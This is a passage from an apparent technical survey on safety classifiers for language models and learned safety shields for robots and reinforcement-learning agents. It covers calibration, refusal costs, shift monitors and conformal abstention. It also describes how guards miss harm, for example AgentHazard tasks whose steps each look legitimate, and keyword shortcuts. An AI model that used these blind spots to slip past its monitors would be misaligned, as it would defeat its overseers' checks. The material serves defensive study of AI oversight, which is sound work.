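Harmful answers are usually rare, which makes both steps harder. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts, and only 3.7% of the 41,944 answers were harmful. To compensate, they tried giving harmful examples more weight in training, or repeating those examples to make up 20% of the data. They then chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances precision (the share of blocked answers that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful answers that are blocked).

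Before fine-tuning, none of the five classifiers had a precision much above 50%. After it, the best one, based on Llama Guard 3, reached 75% precision and 88% recall. As in the earlier Llama Guard example, precision would fall if harm were much rarer. The threshold with the best F1 would then be higher, so a threshold chosen by F1 suits only traffic with a similar share of harmful answers.

Another approach is to fix the share of traffic that the classifier may refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic data that follow a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is acceptable. Anthropic set thresholds at which a classifier system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.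 On Anthropic's own traffic, two systems calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but one was almost twice the other, so the WildChat rate alone was not enough to predict either.

Setting a refusal rate as low as 0.1% also takes a lot of data. In 10,000 harmless conversations, only about 10 would score above the threshold, and the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

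A threshold for complete answers may not suit partial ones either. Mishra and colleagues found that their classifiers separated harmful from harmless answers almost as well from the first 30% of an answer as from the whole, which would let a system stop a harmful answer early. But with the threshold for complete answers, the Llama Guard classifier flagged almost everything when given only the prompt. A system that checks answers as they appear should have a separate threshold for each point at which it checks.

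### When a score is a probability

If letting a harmful answer through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any answer with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. This rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the answers it scores at 1% are harmful, and likewise for other scores.

Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A classifier that is 95% confident in every prediction but right only 80% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.15.

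*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models. The lowest average error was 0.144 on prompts and 0.114 on answers, and several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. When the classifiers judged answers, this reduced Llama Guard's average error from 0.227 to 0.194 but raised the error of another guard, MD-Judge, from 0.114 to 0.145. Liu and colleagues chose the constants on a different dataset, as a developer without labels from live traffic would have to. Temperature scaling also doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help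 a classifier tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on how common harm is. If half the calibration examples are harmful, a score of 90% means the odds that an answer is harmful are 9 to 1. If only one live answer in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful and harmless answers each look the same as before, those odds shrink by a factor of 999. The same score then means the answer has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful.

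### The cost of refusals and computation

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The newer system flagged 0.05% of traffic during a month-long shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic without blocking anything. At ten million conversations a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the earlier rate. Anthropic puts the additional computation at about 1%.

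Most of the saving in computation comes from checking in two stages. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the generator's internal activations, scored every exchange. The generator had already computed those activations, so the probe added almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of both scores decided the outcome. Only about one in 110 of these escalated exchanges ended in a refusal, so the probe could flag far more exchanges than if it had blocked answers by itself.

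A low average refusal rate can still hide a high rate for a few users. If biologists account for 0.1% of conversations and receive half the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would block a quarter of their conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it makes sense to measure refusals separately for the professions and subjects closest to the restricted topics.

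### New requests, new generators and new tasks

Users may ask about new subjects, write in another language, or request harmful help more often, even while the generator stays the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every guard tested did worse on novel prompts than on public benchmarks, with drops from 6.5 to more than 40 percentage points.

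A new generator changes the answers even if the requests stay the same. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, the share of harmful answers ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model. Of the 509 prompts that led to a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 did so with all seven. Labels collected with one generator are therefore a poor guide to which prompts will lead to harmful answers from the next.

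Liu and colleagues compared guards on answers from ten generators. Llama Guard's F1 ranged from 44% to 75%, and its calibration error from 0.105 to 0.494. Some of the variation in F1 may have come from how often each generator gave harmful answers. A guard that blocks 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 92% when half the answers are harmful, but only 63% when one in 20 is. Liu and colleagues also note that guards trained on answers from several generators performed better on the varied answers, so a developer who expects to change generators often should train the guard on answers from more than one.

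The third kind of change is in the task, such as when a chatbot starts working as an agent that edits files and runs commands. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 harmful tasks for computer-use agents, in which each step looks legitimate but the steps are harmful together. It measures how many of the task descriptions four guards flagged.

| Guard | First step only | All steps |
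|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 16.2% |

The first step may be harmless by itself, so the low rates for it are not necessarily errors. The rates for the full task are more worrying. The largest Qwen3Guard model has over ten times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better, so Feng and colleagues blame the training data rather than model size.

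The experiment tested the guards as filters on requests. They did not receive the agent's commands or the results, which might have made the harm easier to recognise. Feng and colleagues also do not report false rejection rates on harmless tasks, so it is unclear how much a lower threshold would help.

A classifier is more likely to interrupt a harmless task if the task is long. If it checks every step and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, it will interrupt about 10% of harmless 100-step tasks, assuming independent errors. Developers should therefore use complete agent runs to set the threshold, and count errors per task.

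### Why guards rely on shortcuts

Most guards learn to predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", after reading a conversation. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) argues that this objective encourages shortcuts. A guard can do well in training by reacting to a phrase that often appears in harmful text and ignoring the rest. When the phrase appears in a harmless context, the guard can be wrong and very confident.

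Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, uses a language model trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides 15% of the words in an answer and measures how well the model predicts them, first with the label "unsafe" and then with the label "safe". The score is

s = log P(answer | prompt, unsafe) − log P(answer | prompt, safe)

If s is above zero, the answer is more likely under the unsafe label than under the safe one. The function 1 / (1 + e^−s) turns s into a probability of harm, assuming safe and unsafe answers are equally common. The real model only estimates these likelihoods, averaging over three random choices of hidden words for each label.

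| Guard | Calibration error | Average F1 | Harmless but dangerous-looking prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 78.1% | 94.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 82.8% | 80.2% |

The last column comes from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". LLaDA-Guard has the fewest false rejections of the three guards with a high F1, but its F1 is only negligibly higher than WildGuard's. Qwen3Guard is slightly better at ranking harmful examples above harmless ones.

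The strongest evidence for shortcuts comes from a test in which Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with both a safe prompt and an unsafe one. The guards had to judge only the answer, so their verdicts should not have changed. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard called an extra 42% of the answers unsafe, WildGuard 31% and LLaDA-Guard 6%. The increase was below 1% for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. Changing the instructions may therefore fix this particular problem with less computation than a new kind of guard like LLaDA-Guard, which needs six passes over each answer.

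### Detecting a shift without labels

Labels usually arrive too late to reveal a sudden change in traffic, but the classifier's scores are available immediately. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested several ways to monitor these scores. The classifiers judged prompts, but the same methods work on scores for answers.

The main monitor uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. The statistic is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the fractions of recent and reference scores below the threshold. If 95% of reference scores but only 70% of recent scores are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.25.

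Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the highest statistic in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values. Each stream in the main experiment had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The table shows the average number of new prompts before the alarm for three of the five kinds of shift, and how often the monitor raised an alarm on a 500-prompt stream with no shift.

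| Classifier | Paraphrased prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Prompts from public jailbreak collections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0% |

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 694 of them (87%), the alarm came after the shift, and the monitor raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The other 106 runs involved false alarms.

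These results are less useful for deployment than they look. Traffic rarely changes from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in one step. A 2% chance of a false alarm per 500 prompts would also mean about 40 false alarms a day at a million prompts a day. The threshold has to suit the volume and variety of traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

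The KS monitor also reacts slowly when only a small part of the traffic changes. In a simulation, it detected 80% of shifts only once about 20% of prompts came from the new source. A CUSUM detector, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with 4% of prompts from the new source, after about 930 prompts. However, on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate barely changed in one of two runs and approached 100% in the other.

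A third method bets repeatedly against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new score gets a p-value, which is small if the score would be unusual in the reference set. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.3 · p^(−0.7) after each score. A p-value of 0.5 roughly halves the stake, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. If nothing has changed, the stake stays the same on average, so very large gains are unlikely. Leong ran 50 overlapping series of bets and raised an alarm when any stake reached 1,000, as it would after four p-values of 0.01 in a row.

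Without separate tuning for each classifier, this method had a false alarm rate of at most 1% on all of them, but it missed more shifts. When new prompts gradually rose to 30% of traffic, it detected 57% of the shifts for Llama Guard, while the KS monitor detected 100%.

None of these methods can detect a shift that leaves the scores unchanged. If a classifier gives new harmful prompts the same low scores as harmless ones, the score distribution looks normal. In a small test with 22 harmful prompts, most of which DeBERTa scored as safe, the KS monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Monitoring the classifier's internal representations may help, because unfamiliar text can look different there even when its score looks normal. In a separate test, such a monitor detected all 120 shifts, with false alarm rates of 0% to 10%.

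### Conformal prediction

A monitor can show that traffic has changed, but the system still has to decide what to do with each answer. Conformal prediction gives a classifier a principled way to abstain. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training.
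2. For each example, compute 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label.
3. Sort these values and take the one in position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new answer, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cutoff.

With 99 examples, the cutoff is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, an answer with a 20% probability of harm gets only the label "harmless", and one with an 80% probability gets only "harmful". Between 30% and 70%, both labels qualify, so the system abstains and can send the answer to a person.

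The guarantee requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. It also holds only on average over all answers. If 1% of answers are harmful, the sets could miss the true label for all of them and still reach 90% coverage. Calibrating a separate cutoff for each label avoids this, but requires enough harmful examples to calibrate on.

In theory, reweighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee when the distribution shifts. Each example gets a weight equal to how much more common that kind of example is in the new traffic. The designer has to estimate these weights. Leong estimated them by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their internal representations. The table shows how often the sets contained the true label before and after a shift to paraphrased harmful prompts.

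| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers because the simple model separated old and new prompts perfectly. Every calibration example then looked equally unlike the new traffic and received the minimum weight, so reweighting had no effect. The procedure gives no error when this happens, so a designer should check how many examples received the minimum weight.

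Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions corrected the weights on the prompts from public jailbreak collections. Coverage rose from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test whether this restores coverage on other shifts. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained, which matters because a system that returned both labels for every input would have perfect coverage without deciding anything.

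The test also fell outside the theory behind reweighting, which assumes that the mix of texts changes while similar texts keep the same labels. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so no weighting could supply the missing harmful examples. After a real shift, labelling a few hundred recent answers is a more reliable way to recalibrate.

### An operating routine

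The routine starts with labeling random samples of both the answers that passed and those the classifier blocked. Reviewers need the passed answers to find false acceptances, since the blocked ones reveal only false rejections. Even if they find no harm in 3,000 random passed answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be close to 0.1%, or nearly 1,000 a day at a million answers a day.

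Reviewers find more errors for the same effort if they sample more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose they label 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring passed answers and find 20 harmful ones. Each labeled answer represents ten, so they estimate that the group contains 200 harmful answers. They still need a random sample of the low-scoring answers, because an unfamiliar kind of harm may score near zero.

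The classifier needs recalibrating for every generator release, even if the classifier itself hasn't changed. Before release, the developer can run the new generator on recent prompts, label a sample of its answers and reset the classifier's threshold. The developer can then use a shadow deployment to measure the refusal rate on live traffic. A linear probe also needs retraining, because its inputs are the activations of one particular generator. The labelled errors can later help retrain the main classifier.

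Between releases, the developer should compare score distributions with those from recent live traffic. This should be done separately for each major language, product and type of task, since a large change in a small group can be hidden in the total. If a change triggers an alarm, the developer should label more answers immediately. Changing the threshold automatically would be risky, because the same alarm can result from more harmful requests, a harmless new use or a fault in the classifier.

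Finally, the system needs a default for answers that the classifier can't judge reliably, such as those in a language missing from the calibration set or those for which conformal prediction returns both labels or neither. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, it is safer to block the answer or switch to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for restricted biology. For milder harms, it may be better to let the answer through and add it to the review sample. Humans can review only a small share of traffic, since even 1% of a million daily answers is 10,000. Review is more practical for agents, which can wait for approval before an irreversible action, such as deleting files or sending money.

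## Shielding robots and reinforcement learning agents with learned safety models

When a shield allows a dangerous movement, that movement changes the situation in which the shield makes its next decision. The new situation may be further from the training data, where the critic is less reliable, so one miss makes another more likely. This is less of a problem for a safety classifier that passes a harmful answer, because the next answer it judges usually comes from the same traffic as before.

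Suppose a shield passes a dangerous action on one decision in 1,000 in familiar situations and on one in 10 in unfamiliar ones. The chance of a miss in the next ten decisions is 1% in a familiar situation, but rises to 65% after a miss takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar. At 15 decisions a second, those ten decisions take less than a second, so a person has little time to step in.

### Shields computed from a known model

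Shielding for reinforcement learning goes back to a 2018 paper by Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) summarises the original method as a monitor that is correct by construction and overrides unsafe actions. Building such a monitor requires a model of at least the part of the system that matters for safety.

Reachability analysis, a related method from control theory, shows what such a model makes possible. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in failures. The value of a state is

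V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) )

A state's value is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on. A car 5 metres from a wall has a positive margin, but if it needs 8 metres to stop, its value is already negative. The shield refuses any action that leads to a state with a negative value. If the model is exact and the system starts in a state with a value of zero or more, the shield always allows at least one action, and the system never fails.

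A learned shield loses this guarantee because an error in any of its learned parts can invalidate the argument behind it. The world model may predict the wrong next state, the learned margin may misidentify which states are failures, and reinforcement learning only approximates V and the safest action.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) recovers part of the guarantee. The method learns a simple model of the system's motion, measures the model's errors on 2,000 held-out transitions, and requires every action to be safe by an extra margin equal to the 95th percentile of those errors. The paper proves that the system stays safe as long as no error exceeds the margin and the shield never has to relax its own condition.

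By design, though, about 5% of errors exceed the margin, or about 50 in a 1,000-step episode. Covering the whole episode with 98% confidence for two safety limits would require a margin that each error has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding. No finite margin based on 2,000 examples can guarantee that. The held-out data also came from random actions, and the trained agent visits different states.

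The method still worked well where the model was accurate. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, an unshielded agent left the permitted track on 23% to 35% of steps, and the shielded agent never did. On a simulated running robot whose feet hit the ground abruptly, the model's errors were about 2,000 times as large as on the cart, and the shielded agent broke the speed limit on 83% of steps.

### A hazard missing from the training data

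Seo and colleagues show that a learned world model can predict a safe outcome for a dangerous path. Their example is a Dubins car, a standard test model that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The map contained two hazards, but the training data had no examples of the car entering one of them. When the world model predicted a path into that hazard, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe location, so a shield that relies on this prediction will let the real car drive into the hazard.

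The shield has to check how unfamiliar an action is in the current state, as well as where the model predicts it will lead. Checking whether the predicted state alone looks familiar doesn't help, because the car has landed in an ordinary, safe position and only the jump is strange.

### How UNISafe works

UNISafe, the shield that Seo and colleagues also used for the Jenga robot, does this in seven steps:

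1. Train a world model on recorded trajectories. It compresses camera images into a latent state, which is a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. Train a classifier to recognise failures, such as a fallen block, from the latent state. Its output ℓ is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
3. Freeze the world model and train an ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks to predict the next latent state. Their disagreement, u, measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data.
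4. Choose a threshold ε that u rarely exceeds on held-out trajectories.
5. Redefine the safety margin as min(ℓ, κ · (ε − u)), where κ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the state is a failure or if the transition into it is too unfamiliar.
6. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn the value V for this new margin, along with a fallback policy that tries to maximise it.
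7. At run time, override a proposed action if its u exceeds ε, or if the predicted next state has a value at or below a small threshold.

Step 5 distinguishes UNISafe from an ordinary alarm, which goes off once the robot is already doing something unfamiliar. Because UNISafe treats unfamiliar transitions as failures, it also gives a low value to states that inevitably lead to them, and the fallback policy learns to steer away earlier.

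The ensemble has to separate lack of data from randomness in the world. Each network predicts a normal distribution, with its own estimate of how random the outcome is. For two networks that predict means a distance d apart and the same standard deviation σ, the measure that Seo and colleagues use becomes

u = log( 2 / (1 + e^(−d²/(4σ²))) )

If the predicted means are 1 apart and both networks predict a standard deviation of 1, u is 0.12, because random variation could easily account for the difference. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.2, u is 0.69, close to the maximum for two networks. When the networks predict the same mean, u is zero no matter how random the outcome is.

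To compare this measure with alternatives, Seo and colleagues trained a shield on 1,000 trajectories in which the Dubins car never entered the danger zone. They could calculate the true value of every state, so they knew which states were unsafe.

| How the shield detects unfamiliar transitions | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement, calibrated threshold | 5% | 7% |
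| Same, threshold 0.3 higher | 56% | 1% |
| Same, threshold 0.3 lower | 3% | 15% |
| Rarity of the predicted state | 44% | 1% |
| Rarity of the state and action together | 12% | 2% |

The fourth row confirms that the predicted state is a poor guide by itself. The first three show how much depends on the threshold.

### What the calibration guarantees

UNISafe sets its threshold with conformal prediction, the method described earlier for safety classifiers, but applies it to whole trajectories. Seo and colleagues held out 30 Jenga trajectories and, for each one, found the level that 90% of its u values stayed below. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 levels.

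If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its transitions fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions but not missed hazards, because the held-out data contain no unfamiliar transitions. Even an infinitely high threshold, which would never detect anything, would satisfy the guarantee.

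Whether UNISafe catches a new hazard therefore depends on whether the networks happen to make different predictions about it. In Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test, the predictions mostly agreed and the car crashed. The world model can also mispredict familiar transitions.

Setting the threshold to give fewer false alarms makes misses more likely. Seo and colleagues note that the threshold tends to be too high when every transition in a familiar trajectory must fall below it, because a single noisy value can determine a trajectory's level.

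### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The main simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. The shield was trained on 3,000 attempts by one task policy, Dreamer. Seo and colleagues then tested it with Dreamer and a second policy, trained by imitation, on normal blocks and on a harder set with different sizes, weights and friction. The table compares UNISafe with the same kind of shield that lacks the uncertainty term.

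| Task policy and blocks | Failures, no shield | Failures, shield without uncertainty | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe | Steps overridden by UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, normal | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Imitation, normal | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| Dreamer, harder | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% | 40% |
| Imitation, harder | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% | 22% |

UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more in every row, and more attempts succeeded than without a shield. The shield without uncertainty reduced failures for the policy that had produced its training data but increased them for the imitation policy. This is probably a mismatch between critic and generator, since the imitation policy would have led the robot into situations that the data covered less well.

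Seo and colleagues tested the shields on a real Franka arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 recorded sequences of movements that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the shield that did not account for uncertainty. The paper's override figures appear to be fractions, not percentages. If so, UNISafe overrode about 19% of steps and the other shield about 8%.

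This is strong evidence that UNISafe can stop known bad sequences, but all 50 sequences tested were bad, so the test didn't measure false alarms. The tower's layout was also the same as in training, apart from small shifts in the blocks. Seo and colleagues say the shield can't reliably filter movements on a completely different tower, although it may detect that the tower is unfamiliar.

More data reduces the benefit of measuring uncertainty. Another Dubins-car experiment added random trajectories, some of which hit the obstacle, to 1,000 careful ones. With no random trajectories, the shield without uncertainty was no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones, while UNISafe was right 84% of the time, averaged over the two classes. With 500 random trajectories, both reached 97%.

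### Training on the action that the robot executed

Many reinforcement learning agents learn with two networks. One proposes actions, and the other, the reward critic, estimates how much future reward each action will bring. When a shield overrides a proposal, the robot executes a different action, and the training data has to record which action caused the outcome.

 

When a shield overrides a proposal, the robot executes a different action, and training has to record which action caused the outcome.

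Suppose an agent keeps proposing to drive at a wall and the shield brakes every time. If the training data pair each proposal with the safe outcome that followed the braking, the reward critic learns that driving at walls is harmless. The same error would be more dangerous in a safety critic trained on this data, because the critic would begin to rate the action as safe and eventually stop blocking it.

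Kushwaha and Biron train the reward critic on the executed action. They prove that the critic then estimates the value of the agent and shield acting together, whereas records of the proposed action are inconsistent whenever it differs from the executed one. They store both actions, so they can also count how often the shield intervenes.

Training data from executed actions includes what happened after each override but not what the blocked action would have done, so a designer can't use it to determine how many blocks were unnecessary. The designer can estimate that number by running blocked actions in a simulator, or on the real robot where a failure would do little harm.

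The gap also affects learning. Kushwaha and Biron use the reward critic's estimates to update the network that proposes actions, and these estimates cover all its proposals, including those the shield would block. The critic has no direct data on the blocked actions, so it may overestimate their value. A penalty on proposals that violate the shield's condition counteracts this. In one of the cart tasks, the shield corrected the trained agent on only about 0.02% of steps. But the penalty also trains the agent to avoid actions the shield wrongly blocks, so it will rarely propose them again.

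### Predicting falls half a second ahead

A legged robot may stumble several steps before it falls, so a critic that predicts only one step ahead can react too late. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic for a simulated four-legged robot to predict whether it will stay upright for the next H steps. They label each recorded state by whether a fall followed within H steps. They also keep a separate store of unsafe examples and include a fixed share of them in every round of training, because falls become rare as the robot improves.

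These labels depend on how the robot was acting when it collected the data. A state counts as safe if the robot happened to recover from it and unsafe if the robot fell, even if a better response would have prevented the fall. UNISafe's value function is instead meant to estimate the outcome of the safest possible response.

Ju and colleagues use an ensemble of critics and average the most pessimistic predictions. If an action fails the safety condition, the shield adjusts it by

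correction = shortfall · a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

where the shortfall is how far the action is from meeting the condition, a is the direction in which changing the action most improves predicted safety, σ is the ensemble's disagreement, and λ sets how reluctant the shield is to relax the condition. If ‖a‖ and λ are both 1, the shield makes the full correction when σ is 0, half of it when σ is 1 and a tenth when σ is 3.

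Uncertainty therefore has almost the opposite effect to the one in UNISafe. A smaller correction makes sense if the critic's suggested direction is unreliable, but it also weakens protection in the least familiar situations. The pessimistic average makes the shield intervene sooner, which only partly offsets this.

In simulation, the robot completed more runs under random action errors and sudden pushes than with ordinary training or another learned shield. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious on terrain unlike its training data, which sometimes made the robot fall more often.

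### A learned ranking behind a hard shield

Zhong and colleagues use a learned model to rank a robot's possible movements, but not to veto them. Their system samples up to 16 candidate movements, and the model ranks them by predicted progress, risk and uncertainty. A separate shield with no learned parts then applies fixed checks, including collisions with mapped obstacles, joint limits and stopping distance. The system executes the highest-ranked candidate that passes every check, so an error in the learned model can only affect the choice among permitted movements.

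They tested the parts separately in 600 simulated episodes per setup.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Hard shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Random choice behind the hard shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| Learned ranking behind the hard shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

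The full system completed significantly more tasks than the hard shield alone. Its 3-point lead over the ranking alone could be due to chance, but it had a third as many collisions.

Collisions still occurred with the hard shield, because the shield's guarantee covers only the hazards in its model of the robot and surroundings. An unseen obstacle or a heavy load that lengthens the stopping distance could still cause a collision. With the same shield, random choices led to more than twice as many collisions as learned ranking did, so a good ranking seems to avoid some dangers that the fixed checks miss. But the learned model would be a poor veto by itself. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, it missed 14% on test data.

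### Certified safe sets learned from data

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) try to learn a certified shield. They look for a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk, not UNISafe's threshold.

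The method starts with the set of all states that satisfy the safety limits. For each state, it uses recorded transitions to estimate the chance of staying in the set, subtracts an allowance for statistical uncertainty, and removes the state if the result is below 1 − ε. Removing states can make others unsafe, so the method repeats the process until it has no more states to remove.

A set found this way may look safe partly because of luck in the data, like the winner of best-of-n. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to find the set and a second, independent one to certify it. The certificate also requires the system's transition probabilities to be a linear function of features the designer already knows, and the shield needs a small safe set to start from.

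The experiment tested the shield on a modified version of MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Without the shield, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the safety limits throughout. With it, all 30 did, for each of two learning algorithms. The experiment used a hand-tuned allowance for uncertainty instead of the one from the theory, so it supports the approach but doesn't test the certificate.

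A per-step certificate also gives a weaker guarantee over many steps. If the chance of staying inside is at least 99.9% at each step, the guaranteed chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps is only 37%. The method is also hard to scale, since even this task, with two state variables and three actions, needed a grid of 6,000 points.

### When the fallback fails

Detecting a danger is useful only if the fallback can avoid it. Suppose a robot's task policy proposes 50 dangerous actions, the shield catches 90% of them, and the fallback succeeds in 80% of those cases. That leaves 14 failures, 5 because the shield missed the danger and 9 because the fallback didn't avoid it. Raising the detection rate to 99% would still leave about 10 failures, while raising the fallback's success rate to 98% would leave about 6.

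Learned fallbacks are prone to the same errors as the critic. UNISafe's fallback maximises predicted safety, so like best-of-n it favours actions that the critic overrates. The uncertainty term reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Seo and colleagues started the Dubins car in 181 positions where it was heading for an obstacle but could still avoid it. The fallback succeeded in 82% of them, compared with 63% without the uncertainty term. In this test they also used the car's true position to waive the uncertainty penalty outside the map, which a robot relying on its cameras couldn't do.

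They also suggest that the robot stop and ask for help when the fallback's own action is too unfamiliar, meaning that its u exceeds ε. In the Jenga task, a modest change in a block's colour did not trigger this check, but a much larger visual change did.

Stopping is reasonable for an arm fixed to a table, but a walking robot may fall if it stops, and a fast vehicle needs room to brake. Zhong and colleagues address this by permitting a movement only if the robot could still perform a pre-verified stop at the end of it. After stopping, the robot can back up to an earlier state, look for new candidates or call a person. MountainCar had no such option, so when the car left the certified set, the experiment ended or reset, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

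A designer can test a fallback by starting it from the states in which the shield intervened and counting failures. If it often fails, the shield should intervene earlier, while the fallback can still recover.

### The cost of excess caution

Failure rates need to appear alongside completed tasks and interventions, because a robot that never moves has no collisions. In the block task, a version of UNISafe that did not separate lack of data from randomness had slightly fewer failures than the standard one (18% against 20%), but it overrode 51% of steps instead of 38% and completed 54% of attempts instead of 72%. Per 100 attempts, that is 2 fewer failures and 18 fewer successes, so the more cautious version is the better choice only if preventing one failure matters more than nine successes.

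A cautious shield can also block movements that a task requires. In MountainCar, for example, the car has to build up speed near the edge of the safe region. Without the shield, two learning algorithms each reached the goal in 23 of 30 runs. With it, one reached the goal in 28 runs and the other in 20.

During training, too much intervention by a shield can stop an agent from learning. Kushwaha and Biron tried making their shield stricter on a simulated walking robot with a speed limit. At the standard setting, the robot broke the limit on 37% of steps. At a stricter setting, the shield overrode 85% of the robot's actions and violations fell to 6.7%, but only because the robot barely learned to walk. At an even stricter setting, the shield usually found no action that met its condition and relaxed the condition, and violations rose to 84.5%. They ran each of the stricter settings only once.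 An agent with no shield, trained with an adjustable penalty for speeding, broke the limit on only 3.3% of steps and earned slightly more reward than the agent with the standard shield.

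## Retraining the critic on the proposals it will judge

The safeguards so far limit the damage a critic can do where it is unreliable. Retraining it on proposals like the ones it will judge is meant to make it reliable there. One round is rarely enough, because the new critic changes which proposals selection and training favor. Once proposals with a particular flaw stop earning high scores, others take the top places, and the new critic may overrate some of those.

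### Reweighting old data

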